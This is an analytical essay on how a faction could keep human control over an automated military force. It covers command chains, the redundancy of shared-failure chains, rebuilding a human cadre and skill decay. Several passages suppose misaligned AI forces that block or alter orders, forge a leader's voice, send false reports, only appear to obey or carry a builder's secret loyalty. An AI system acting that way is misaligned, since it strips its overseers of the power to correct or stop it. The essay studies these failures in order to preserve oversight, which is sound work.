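People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to trust it. People with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected how people responded.

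A faction's officers would probably include many people in the range where over-reliance was greatest, since they would use AI every day without knowing how it works. But the respondents were members of the public answering a survey, and they faced no danger or angry superior. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there is no reason to expect them to judge differently. That may be true of the judgement itself, but an officer who has to explain to a junta why he overruled its software is less likely to act as the respondents did.

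Fortune (2025) reports on a *Washington Post* investigation of facial recognition in American policing, which detailed eight wrongful arrests and found that some officers appeared to treat the software's suggestions as facts. These cases show that some officers defer to software, but not how common this is, because they include only wrongful arrests that came to light.

A person can also have a free choice among options the software has already picked. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) set out five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, AI gathers data and a person makes the decision. In the middle, the AI acts within limits while a person supervises. At the highest, people apply their judgement to the design and the rules but play no part when the system acts. Annett and Giordano consider passive monitoring insufficient and want enforced reviews. Their scheme is an argument rather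 than a measurement, but it shows why job titles are a poor guide to how much people decide. An officer could still be called a "targeting officer" at most of these levels while deciding less and less.

Approval times would help to show whether people are really deciding. Kahn gives none from real operations, but a faction could take them from its own records. If an officer approves 1,440 arrests in an eight-hour shift, he spends at most 20 seconds on each on average, which is too little time to check much evidence. Slow approvals are weaker evidence that he is really deciding, because he may have spent the time on something else.

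The approval rate is harder to interpret. An officer who approves 99% of the software's recommendations may be careless, or the software may be right 99% of the time. The faction could tell the difference by planting 100 clearly wrong recommendations and checking, before anyone acts on them, how many he rejects. If he rejects only five, counting his role as fully human because he gives every approval himself would be misleading.

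Automation bias does not necessarily remove the power to withhold. An officer who approves everything on an ordinary day might still refuse everything if the junta rang and told him to. The main harm of his habit is that he won't notice when the software starts arresting the wrong people, so the junta may not learn in time that it needs to ring him. He will also get worse at judging cases himself if he never has to.

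A larger human share of the work is not always better. Kahn points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the computer handles the launch more safely. The human share of flying is zero for those few seconds, but the pilot has not lost control of the aircraft, since he can take over straight afterwards. A faction can likewise automate a task safely if its people can take it back when they need to.

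### How many people are enough

The best-known figures on how many people it takes to control a country come from Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). He divided the number of soldiers and police by the number of inhabitants in various places, some peaceful and some in revolt.

| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| United States, ordinary policing | 2.3 |
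| Punjab, campaign against Sikh militants | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, US intervention in 1965 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 |
| Northern Ireland | about 20 |

Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and warned that having enough people does not guarantee success. He did not set 20 per 1,000 as a rule, though later writers often treat it as the number needed to pacify a country. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that the number needed depends on strategy. For example, protecting and controlling the population takes more people than pursuing the enemy.

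The junta's 200,000 posts come to exactly 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. Its 8,000 armed people come to 0.8 per 1,000, about a third of the American figure for ordinary policing. If the machines stopped, those 8,000 could not police a calm country to American standards, let alone a rebellious one. All 80,000 human staff come to 8 per 1,000, which would be a reasonable number if the clerks and camera operators could patrol streets. The unarmed staff may therefore matter more than the armed ones on the day after an override.

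Stopping the machines is a different job, and much smaller forces have sometimes seized a state. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so the junta's 8,000 people would make ten or more, which is plenty by the standard of past coups but far too few by Quinlivan's.

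Neither standard fits a fight against machines very well. Quinlivan's numbers depend on population because soldiers putting down a revolt have to guard villages, check papers and protect people from insurgents everywhere at once. He stresses that the number of soldiers needed had very little to do with the number of guerrillas. People trying to stop an automated force only have to take and hold the places the machines depend on, so the number of people needed depends on how many such places there are and how well the machines defend them.

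Suppose there are 30 depots, control centres and power stations that matter, and each needs 60 armed people on duty day and night. With three shifts a day, that takes

30 × 60 × 3 = 5,400 people

The junta's 8,000 would be more than enough. If there are 100 such places, it needs 18,000 and has fewer than half that many. The answer does not depend on the country's population, but building more depots would change it a great deal.

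This calculation assumes that people can reach the sites, but the war in Ukraine suggests that they might not be able to. Drones there threaten anything that moves within about 20 kilometres of the front, and Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. The comparison isn't exact, because those drones have skilled human pilots and army support, but 8,000 people with rifles would probably suffer very heavy losses crossing open ground to reach a guarded depot. Sixty people who already work inside the depot might be more useful than a thousand in a barracks across the city.

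Coups are also a poor guide because a small group can win against a large army when most of the army stays out of the fight. Officers who are unsure which side will win may wait, bargain or join whoever seems to be ahead. Machines that have stopped obeying the junta have no careers to protect and may have no reason to wait. But if most of them do nothing when they receive conflicting orders, a few battalions might be enough. The junta cannot tell which is more likely from the number of soldiers it has.

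A faction can at least count the people at each site its machines depend on. It should know how many armed people are inside on an ordinary night, how many of the staff could shut the site down, and how many of those jobs the machines could take over within a week. Someone should visit at three in the morning to check, because the payroll may list people who left years ago.

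## Human command chains independent of the automated force

The people inside a depot can shut it down only if somebody tells them to and they believe the order is genuine. A command chain is the people and links that carry an order from a leader to those who execute it. If the chain relies on the automated force at any point, the force can block an override there without using violence.

Suppose the junta's chairman wants the night crew at the main battery depot to stop charging drones. Normally he would use the same command software that directs the drones to look up the officer on duty and message him. His order has to get through seven steps.

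| Step | What software could do | How people could manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| The chairman learns that drones are arresting the wrong people | Leave the arrests out of his daily report | Send officers to visit the police stations |
| He finds out who commands the depot tonight | Give the wrong name, or transfer a loyal officer beforehand | Keep a duty list on paper |
| He sends the order | Block it, delay it or change it | Use a courier, or radios that neither the force nor a private network owner can switch off |
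| The officer checks that the order is genuine | Reject it, or cancel it in an imitation of the chairman's voice | Compare it with a code in a sealed envelope |
| The crew reaches the switches | Keep the electronic doors locked | Carry mechanical keys |
| The crew holds the depot for several days | Stop its pay, food and fuel | Draw on cash and stores that people control |
| The officer reports back | Send a false report that charging has stopped | Send someone the chairman knows to look |

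The chairman would soon notice if his order never arrived, but he would take longer to notice if it arrived four hours late or if the software had changed one digit so that the wrong depot shut down. A false report at the last step could hide the delay or the change for days.

A seven-step command chain works only if every step works. If each step has a 98.5% chance of working, independently of the others, the whole chain works with probability 0.985⁷, or about 90%. If each has a 95% chance, that probability drops to about 70%.

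Authentication may be the hardest step to get right, because an order to disable the junta's own drones looks so much like mutiny. An officer who receives it by phone has good reason to doubt it, and even if the automated force couldn't block the call, it might still persuade him to wait. A code in an envelope can confirm the order only if no machine has ever stored or read it.

The officer must also be able to act without the software's permission. If the switch room opens only when the command system approves, he is part of the automated force's chain of command. The junta could give him standing orders to shut the depot if no courier has come for 24 hours. He could then act without receiving a message, but he would also shut the depot if a courier's car broke down and delayed him past the deadline.

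To measure a chain's independence, the junta could switch off every link the force uses or maintains, send an order to all 30 depots by human means, and count how many carry it out in time. The order can be harmless, such as hanging a red cloth on the gate, so that the test doesn't reveal what the chain is for. If 27 depots hang the cloth within two hours, the chain reaches 90% of them. The junta still wouldn't know whether the officers would obey a more dangerous order.

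### Counting separate forces

A faction with only one human chain has no alternative if its commander refuses to act. Coup researchers have a way of counting the alternatives, because rulers who fear their own army often divide their soldiers among rival organisations, a strategy known as counterbalancing. One such count, the effective number of military organisations, comes from Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*. They took the formula from Laakso and Taagepera, who had used it in 1979 to count political parties:

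effective number = 1 / Σs²

Here s is each organisation's share of total personnel. *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, by Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, counts every military or paramilitary organisation that could fight on the ground, including regular troops and active reserves but not standing reserve forces.

Suppose the junta's 8,000 armed people belong to an army of 5,600, a palace guard of 1,600 and a militarised police force of 800. Their shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the effective number is

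1 / (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 1 / 0.54 ≈ 1.85

Three equal forces would score 3 and a single force would score 1. The junta scores less than 2 because its army is much larger than its other two forces.

The formula uses only shares, which makes it a poor guide to automation. If the junta automated nine out of ten jobs in each force, it would have 560 soldiers, 160 guards and 80 police, and the score would still be 1.85. If it automated only the army, cutting it to 1,600 people, the total would halve to 4,000 but the score would rise to

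1 / (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²) ≈ 2.78

An observer who relied on the score would think that the junta had more human alternatives than before.

### What the count predicts

Coups are the closest thing to a test of this measure, because a coup also depends on which armed people act and which stand aside. *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (Böhmelt and Pilster, 2015) found that between 1975 and 1999, coup attempts were least likely in countries with about two equally strong armed organisations, and more likely in countries with fewer or more. The pattern did not hold for whether attempts succeeded.

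De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found nearly the opposite. In her data, counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed but no less common, and creating a new security force raised the odds of an attempt the following year.

The two studies may have conflicting results partly because they count different things. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of De Bruin's later book, quotes her definition of a counterweight as a force outside the regular military chain of command, such as a republican guard or secret police. The effective number depends on how personnel are divided, regardless of who commands them. Fitting a straight line to a U-shaped relationship can also make it look like no relationship, because the falling and rising halves cancel out.

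The kind of force seems to matter as well. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin found that new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant relationship with that risk. The effective number gives a militia and a guard of equal size the same weight. De Bruin accepts that she cannot rule out reverse causation, in which rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup.

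Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, give some support to that possibility. They scored coup risk from the strength of civil society, the regime's legitimacy and whether the country had recently had a coup. They scored counterbalancing from the number of military and paramilitary organisations and the relative size of the paramilitary forces. Across 124 countries from 1966 to 1986, each extra point of coup risk was associated with 0.296 more points of counterbalancing, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. The difference in counterbalancing between the regimes at lowest and highest risk was about one and a half standard deviations.

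Having many separate forces may therefore be a sign that a ruler is in danger rather than in control. A long period without a successful coup isn't reliable evidence of safety either. Belkin and Schofer point out that both France and Syria had gone more than thirty years without one. France had little underlying risk, whereas Syria's rulers had blocked coups with patronage, rival forces and an army stacked with their own ethnic group.

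Rulers also copy one another. Böhmelt and colleagues studied 145 states from 1976 to 2005 and found that countries with past coups tended to follow the level of counterbalancing in countries with a similar history. A ruler may therefore have three forces because his peers do, whether or not any of those forces could act alone.

None of these studies involved machines, but De Bruin's explanation for why coups fail may also apply to a machine takeover. According to The Strategy Bridge, she compared sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that the threat of resistance from forces that stood to lose their position under a new regime held plotters back more than the difficulty of coordinating did. Such a takeover would threaten every human force, so the army might have as much reason to resist as the palace guard. The outcome would then depend on whether each force could find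 out what was happening and act on it, which the effective number does not measure.

Having more forces may also make it harder for them to act together. Pilster and Böhmelt argue that coup-proofing weakens soldiers' initiative and coordination between units, and they found that countries did worse on the battlefield the more they had coup-proofed relative to their opponents. De Bruin said in an interview with Hamilton College that counterbalancing can cause resentment within the armed forces and make a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war. An override that has to take 30 depots in the same hour could fail if the palace guard and the army got in each other's way or started shooting at each other.

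A fall in the count towards 1 is a warning if it happens because a force has disbanded or merged with another. A rise means little until someone has checked the headcounts and whether the forces could operate separately.

### When separate chains fail together

Suppose the junta's army, palace guard and police each have their own commander but all use the same radio network. Their effective number is still 1.85, because the formula does not account for the network. The network is a shared dependence, a component whose failure disables several supposedly separate chains at once.

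Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate how much this matters. The beta-factor model, which they developed in the 1970s for nuclear power plants, starts with the probability p that a chain fails when someone needs it. A fraction β of those failures come from a shared cause that disables every chain, and the rest happen independently. For n chains,

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If three command chains each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. If a fifth of each chain's failures come from causes that disable all three, that probability rises to 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 0.02. This is about twenty times higher, even though each chain is as reliable as before.

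| Number of chains | Nothing shared | A tenth of failures shared | A fifth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

If a fifth of failures are shared between command chains, adding a fourth chain helps very little. Giving one of the junta's three forces a separate radio system would help much more, if it halved the shared fraction.

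Engineers estimate β from failure records, and values between 1% and 10% are common for industrial hardware. A faction has no such records for its command chains, but it can look for shared components by switching off the radio network, the code server, the payroll system and the main power supply, one at a time, and checking which chains still work. If switching off the code server silences all three forces, the junta has only one chain while the server is down.

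The model underestimates the risk from a hostile force because it treats failures as accidents. A radio network may break down by chance once in ten years, but a misaligned force trying to prevent an override could disable it just when humans needed it. In that case, the rate of past breakdowns is a poor guide to the risk. The model also assumes that a shared failure disables every chain, but two forces might share a fuel depot that the third doesn't use.

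### What nuclear command shows

Nuclear command is the best-documented attempt to keep human chains separate and authenticated. The United States wanted to ensure that no single officer could launch a missile and that no single broken link could prevent a launch. Under the two-person rule, two officers staff each underground launch centre for its Minuteman missiles. They check any launch order against codes from a safe with two locks, one for each officer, then turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also requires the crew of another centre to do the same.

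Orders can reach the crews by land line, satellite and several kinds of radio, including from aircraft if the ground stations are gone. As designed, this command chain is among the most independent, but some of its links have turned out to share components.

On 24 November 1961, the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and missiles, lost contact with the air defence command and the early-warning radar in Greenland. A motor had overheated at a relay station in Colorado that all the lines passed through. The lines were meant to follow separate routes, so losing all of them at once looked like an attack, and bomber crews prepared to take off.

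In October 2010, a Wyoming base lost normal communication with 50 missiles for up to an hour. Five launch centres shared responsibility for those missiles so that the others could take over if one failed. The Air Force found that a faulty circuit card in a computer at one centre had disrupted the communications that all five used.

A faction needs reports from people who have seen an event for themselves, because officers who read the same false dashboard will agree with each other. On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The screens agreed because they all displayed data from one computer system, into which someone had fed a training scenario. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned within minutes that there was no attack.

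People can share a fault too. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people who should have checked the missiles skipped or rushed the check, and the mistake went unnoticed for about 36 hours. If each person relies on someone else to look carefully, adding another person to the chain may not make it much safer.

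These incidents are too few to estimate β, but they show that even a country that spent decades and vast sums on separate chains could miss a shared component until it broke. A faction that has only inspected its wiring diagrams should not assume it has found every shared component.

In nuclear command, authentication codes prove that an order came from an authorised source, but not that it is lawful or sane. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to fire came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course. The two-person rule applies to the officers who carry out a launch order, but the president can give one alone.

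The comparison with missiles is limited because a drone may continue its patrol when a communications link fails, leaving humans unable to override it. A missile that receives no order stays in its silo, so the same failure usually prevents an attack. A faction could design its drones to shut down unless they receive a new code from a human every day. Losing contact would then stop the drones, but only if people controlled the codes and the locks that enforce them, and the machines could not remove the locks while repairing each other. An enemy who jammed the codes could also disarm the faction within a day.

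### Several providers and shared authority

If one company's AI runs every weapon, the whole automated force depends on that company. Forethought therefore proposes that militaries develop their AI using systems from several independent AI projects, mainly to reduce the risk that a single developer builds in a secret loyalty.

The beta-factor model gives a rough idea of what this would achieve. Suppose each provider's machines have a 10% chance of ignoring their commander, and the force comes either from a single provider or equally from three.

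| Outcome | One provider | Three, nothing shared | Three, a fifth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a third of the force is lost | 10% | 27% | 24% |
| At least two-thirds is lost | 10% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| The whole force is lost | 10% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

These invented numbers illustrate a real trade-off. With three providers, a ruler is more likely to lose control of some of his machines and less likely to lose control of all of them. This helps him only if he can deal with the machines that disobey. If the other two-thirds stand by, the disobedient third may be enough to take the capital. If they fight, he is relying on some machines to obey him so that he can override the others. He still needs people for the 2% of cases in which no machines obey.

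Providers with different owners may still train on similar data, buy the same chips, rent the same data centres or use the same AI model to write their code. Forethought addresses the last of these by proposing several AI projects, not just several contractors. But an army also wants its drones to exchange targets and avoid shooting each other down, so it will probably connect them all to one network, which they would then all depend on.

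Separate providers are probably better protection against sabotage than against common mistakes. Someone who wanted to insert a secret loyalty would have to corrupt three companies instead of one. But if a standard training method tends to produce systems that only appear to obey, all three companies could make the same mistake independently. So β may be well above a fifth for the risk of losing override, which would make the invented figures in the table too optimistic.

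Forethought also proposes that no one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto. The effect on a faction's ability to override its automated forces depends on whether stop orders need the same approvals.

Suppose three officials can each be reached in time with probability 0.9, independently of one another. If a stop order needs all three, it goes out with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. If any one of them can give it, the probability is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. In the Minuteman system, a launch normally needs two centres, but another crew can send a command to block it. But if any one official can stop the force, a plotter among the three could disarm the government just before a coup.

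Like a single approver's veto, the rule is enforceable only if the weapon physically cannot fire without the approvals, for example because its lock requires keys held by different officials.

Forethought acknowledges that many of its rules will be hard to design and that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. It developed the rules for democracies, where legislatures and courts can resist such a leader. A president who has already taken power by force faces no such resistance, and might well put the whole automated force under his own command. A junta may be more willing to divide control, since few of its members would want a colleague to command all of it.

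An assessor can check how far a faction has divided control by recording how many people must agree before each unit can attack and how many must agree before it stops. The numbers in the official rules may be wrong, so the assessor should ask the officials to try giving both orders with one of them out of reach and the command network switched off.

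## The time needed to rebuild a human force

A human command chain is useless if there are too few people to carry out its orders. The junta has 8,000 armed people but would need 18,000 to hold 100 sites. The president has only a few hundred ceremonial troops. Both could recruit and train more people, but they may not have enough time.

Rebuild time is the time needed to raise a human force able to do the enforcement work that matters. The clock starts when the faction has good reason to think it needs such a force, and stops when those people can do the work in a test. A faction can count on rebuilding only if

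rebuild time < survival time

where survival time is how long the faction could stay in power without the automated force's cooperation.

Rebuilding has several stages, some of which can overlap. The junta's plan might look like this:

| Stage | Months | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to rebuild | 3 | At once |
| Recruiting | 6 | After the decision |
| Training individuals | 5 | As recruits arrive |
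| Buying and issuing equipment | 8 | After the decision |
| Preparing officers and sergeants | 12 | After the decision |
| Training together as units | 6 | Once people and equipment are ready |

The last recruit arrives six months after the decision and finishes training five months later, so recruiting and individual training take 11 months together. Equipment takes 8 months and officers take 12, but all this work runs in parallel, so only the longest part counts. The rebuild time is

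3 + 12 + 6 = 21 months

Buying rifles twice as fast would save no time. Preparing officers in six months instead of twelve would save only one month, because the junta would still have to wait for its recruits.

### How long recruiting takes

The most detailed official figures on recruiting come from the Selective Service System, the agency that would run a US military draft. Its target is to deliver the first draftees 193 days after mobilisation. GAO's *DOD Should Reevaluate Requirements for the Selective Service System* (2012), a review by Congress's audit office, traces this number to a 1994 Department of Defense memorandum, although CNAS's *Back to the Drafting Board* (2024), a think tank study, describes it as current law. The department had previously wanted the first draftees after 13 days and 100,000 after 30, but it added six months to both targets because it expected its existing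 forces to be enough for most wars. The 193 days therefore show how long the department was willing to wait, which may differ greatly from how long a draft would take.

Agency officials gave GAO their own estimates:

| State of the agency | Days until the first draftees |
|---|---|
| Official target | 193 |
| As staffed in 2012 | 285 |
| In standby, with 93 staff and a working register | 830 |
| Abolished | 920 |

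None of these figures includes military training. *Selective Service*, an earlier GAO review, reported that in 1997 the agency could still meet the target under its plans. By 2012 it would have missed the target by 92 days because it had fewer people to open local offices. The United States drafted nobody in those years, so the delay had no visible effect.

The two longest estimates are very uncertain. Officials based them loosely on outdated plans and had never gone from standby to a draft. They also had a reason to give high numbers, because these supported keeping their agency open. In 1940 the United States had no working draft agency when it passed a draft law, but it inducted its first draftees about two months later. However, a small military planning staff had been preparing for a draft since 1926.

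A faction might also care less about fairness than the American agency, which keeps about 11,000 unpaid volunteers ready to hear claims for exemption. A junta could skip the hearings and round people up, but that takes police, whom the junta has mostly replaced.

The American register of potential draftees has also become less complete. GAO puts the registration rate at 92% for 2010. *Which Americans Will Be Automatically Registered for Military Draft, and When?* (2026) reports that it fell from 84% to 81% in 2024, and the Selective Service System's *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* (2026) gives 78.7% for the end of 2025. Congress has ordered the agency to register men automatically from federal records by 18 December 2026. The agency sent a proposed rule to the White House in March and withdrew it in July. El Cronista's *Automatic draft registration is set to start next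 month* reports that the agency has not replaced the rule or explained how it will meet the unchanged deadline.

Automatic registration would make the list more complete, but people on it would still need medical and other checks. CNAS estimates that a draft could require the military to evaluate up to 500,000 people within 193 days, or about 2,600 a day. The military has recently had backlogs with ordinary volunteers. The register contains little beyond names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, so a junta with a similar list could not use it to identify people who can repair drones.

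A faction could time recruitment in an exercise, as long as it tests the speed it needs. In the late 1970s, the Department of Defense wanted 100,000 draftees within 60 days, but the Selective Service System thought it would need 125 days, according to *What Are the Capabilities of the Selective Service System?*, a GAO review from that period. When the agency joined a mobilisation exercise in October 1978, it tested its procedures for meeting the 125-day schedule. GAO said it should have tested the procedures for meeting the 60-day one.

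### From recruits to working units

Individual training can take weeks or years. The US Army began lengthening its infantry course from 14 weeks to 22 in 2018. Britain has trained Ukrainian recruits in about five weeks because Ukraine needed them at the front. American police academies average roughly 20 weeks of basic training, while German police train for two and a half to three years.

Soldiers who have finished their individual training still need to learn to work together. In 1942 the US Army planned to have a new infantry division ready for combat 10 to 12 months after activating it. It started each division with more than a thousand experienced officers and soldiers from an existing one, then added about 14,000 others, mostly new recruits. The Army activated the 88th Infantry Division, one of the first to consist largely of draftees, in July 1942. The division took over part of the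 front in Italy 20 months later, in March 1944. Divisions also had to wait for ships and for commanders to need them, so some of the delay was unrelated to training. The Army also repeatedly took trained men out of new divisions to fill gaps elsewhere, so those divisions had to train replacements.

A force that only has to hold depots and patrol streets doesn't need all the skills of a Second World War division, such as coordinating artillery. But its leaders still need experience, which is hard to gain quickly. American battalion commanders usually have more than 15 years of service. A faction can promote people early, as armies do in wartime, but they would be learning the job during an emergency, and their mistakes may get people killed.

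Estimates of how long it takes to rebuild a modern army can be badly wrong. In 2023 American intelligence officials expected Russia to need years to rebuild its ground forces after its losses in Ukraine. In April 2024 the American general commanding NATO's forces told Congress that Russia's army was already 15% larger than when it invaded. He was counting people, who may have been less well trained than those they replaced. Germany, by contrast, announced plans in 2025 to expand its active forces from about 180,000 people to 260,000 by 2035. It has money and an intact officer corps but relies mainly on volunteers. Headcount can also be misleading. The United States dissolved Iraq's army in 2003, and the army that replaced it collapsed at Mosul in 2014, although it greatly outnumbered its attackers.

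### Why the remaining cadre matters most

A cadre is a core of experienced people around whom a larger force can form. Its size matters because experienced people have to train the new ones.

Suppose the president wants 100,000 soldiers and police, with one instructor for every ten recruits. He needs 10,000 instructors. If each instructor can prepare one more in a time d, the number of instructors doubles every d years. Starting from n instructors, the time to reach N is

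T = d × log₂(N / n)

| Instructors at the start | Years to reach 10,000 if they double every year | Years if they double every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 16.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 24.9 |
| 0 | No finite time | No finite time |

Past military expansions give a rough idea of d. The US Army grew from about 190,000 people in 1939 to 8.3 million in 1945, doubling about every 13 months. The German army had about 4,000 officers in 1933 and more than 20,000 in 1939, doubling roughly every two and a half years. These figures count soldiers and officers rather than instructors, and both armies could call on veterans of the First World War. A faction that had been automated for a generation would probably expand more slowly.

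A faction may also not notice the danger as it cuts its cadre, because under the formula each cut of the same size adds more to the rebuild time than the one before. If the president has 1,000 instructors and dismisses 100, he adds only about eight weeks. If he has 100 and dismisses 90, he saves fewer salaries but adds 3.3 years.

If a faction starts with no instructors, doubling their number still produces none, so the first ones have to come from outside or teach themselves. People can learn a good deal from manuals and mistakes, but the model cannot be used to estimate how long that would take.

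One year is also far too long for simple skills. A mechanic who knows how to disable a drone charger could teach 20 people in an afternoon, and each of them could teach 20 more the next day. The president might be able to prepare people to switch off the machines within weeks, but need years to prepare a police force to take over afterward. He should estimate the two separately and count the instructors for each role, because marksmanship instructors can't make up for a lack of people who can teach recruits how to open a patrol robot's battery compartment.

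### Shortcuts and the dependence they add

Recalling veterans would shorten the rebuilding time because they are already trained. A faction can count those who left within the last five years, are still fit and would answer a call. That number falls every year after automation because nobody new joins the group. Veterans also have reasons to refuse, especially if the faction dismissed them to save money.

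Foreign trainers can start quickly and don't need a local cadre of experienced soldiers. Britain and its partners have trained more than 50,000 Ukrainians since 2022. But a foreign government could withdraw its trainers during the crisis or demand concessions for keeping them there. When American contractors left Afghanistan in 2021, the Afghan air force lost most of the people who maintained its aircraft. A president who replaces his automated force with one that needs foreign mechanics might be able to override the machines only with another government's approval.

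Militias already have members, leaders and often weapons. But they may be loyal to a local politician or an ethnic group instead of the faction. De Bruin found that new militias raise the risk of a coup attempt, which is another reason for caution. A militia that knows a district well could still help guard a substation there.

AI tutors could remove the main limit in the instructor model, because one program can teach thousands of people at once. They could explain how a robot works, set exercises and correct mistakes. They would be less useful for live-fire training or for showing a new sergeant how to calm a frightened squad, so they would shorten some stages of training more than others.

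Automated tutors also add the most worrying dependence, because a tutor that runs on the automated force's network, or uses the same underlying model, may teach recruits the wrong way to disable a drone. The recruits would then all make the same mistake when they had to disable one. A safer tutor would come from a different developer and run on isolated computers. Recruits should also have to disable real machines while human engineers watch, since a written exam set by the tutor would repeat its errors.

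### How skills fade when machines take over

The number of instructors on the payroll can overstate how many are still able to train recruits. An officer who led patrols for 15 years but has spent the last five watching a screen may have forgotten much of what he would have to teach.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how well people perform after a period without practice. The longer the period, the more performance fell. After more than a year, it was 1.4 standard deviations below its level at the end of training. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person then performed worse than about 92% of people had when their training ended. Skills that depended on thinking or accuracy faded more than physical skills or those that depended on speed.

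Those results suggest that the president's officers would remember how to handle a rifle better than how to plan an operation. However, in much of this research people train only briefly on unfamiliar tasks, and an officer with years of practice may forget more slowly. He may also relearn faster than a new recruit, so a refresher course could restore much of what he has lost.

Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because they train for a long time and then let automation do most of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out what to do next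 and recognising failed instruments. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a simulated approach by hand. Those with less recent practice flew less accurately, so physical skills fade too.

The sample of 16 is small, and neither study followed the same pilots over time. Pilots must also pass regular simulator checks, so they probably keep more of their skill than officers who take no such tests.

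The most direct evidence on AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps at the end of 2021. The software was on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those without AI in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

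Before they used AI, doctors performing colonoscopies found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using AI, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. They had never stopped doing examinations without AI, so a simple lack of practice cannot explain the result. They may have searched less carefully because they had come to expect the software to point things out.

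The study did not compare these centres with others that had no AI, so some other change over the winter may explain the result. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Even after adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower. But the average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

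The finding gives a faction reason to test its instructors without their software soon after it introduces AI, instead of waiting for them to retire. It could ask 50 of them to plan a week's patrols on paper and ask retired officers to mark the results. If only 20 pass, it should use 20 in the formula for that skill, at least until the others have taken a refresher course.

### How long the faction could survive

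How long the faction can survive depends on how its machines stop following orders. If they attack the faction, it may have only hours, which is too little time to rebuild a human force. If they halt, its survival depends on how people behave when nobody is policing them. When Montreal's police went on strike in October 1969, looting and bank robberies broke out the same day, and the government called in soldiers. Finland's police struck for just over two weeks in 1976 without a comparable breakdown. A government that took power by force would probably see disorder closer to Montreal's, and it would also have to worry about armed rivals.

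The faction might survive for years if the machines keep patrolling but don't follow some of its orders. It would survive only because the force still does most of what the faction wants, which could change without warning.

Suppose the junta could last three months if its machines halted, but its rebuild time is 21 months. It would have to start rebuilding at least 18 months before they halted. It won't know that date in advance, so it has to either start while everything still seems fine or shorten the 18-month gap.

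Keeping more trained people lengthens survival time and shortens rebuild time. Another 10,000 reservists would leave fewer people to train, and could guard the ministries and food depots while training continued. If they raised survival time to nine months and cut rebuild time to eight, the junta would just meet the condition. But a one-month margin is smaller than the likely error in either number. In 2012, American officials' estimate for delivering draftees, which is only one stage, was three months longer than their target.

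### Whether the force would allow it

The calculation so far assumes the machines do nothing to prevent the rebuild. They would almost certainly be able to detect it. Rebuilding a force of thousands means advertising jobs, paying wages, opening barracks and buying rifles, and an automated force that runs surveillance, payroll and procurement would have records of all of it.

Governments have hidden military training before. In the 1920s Germany trained pilots at a secret airfield in the Soviet Union because the Treaty of Versailles banned it from having an air force. Hiding training from the president's own surveillance system could be harder, because that system may read all his government's payrolls and his ministers' messages, whereas the foreign inspectors enforcing the treaty could not read every German payroll.

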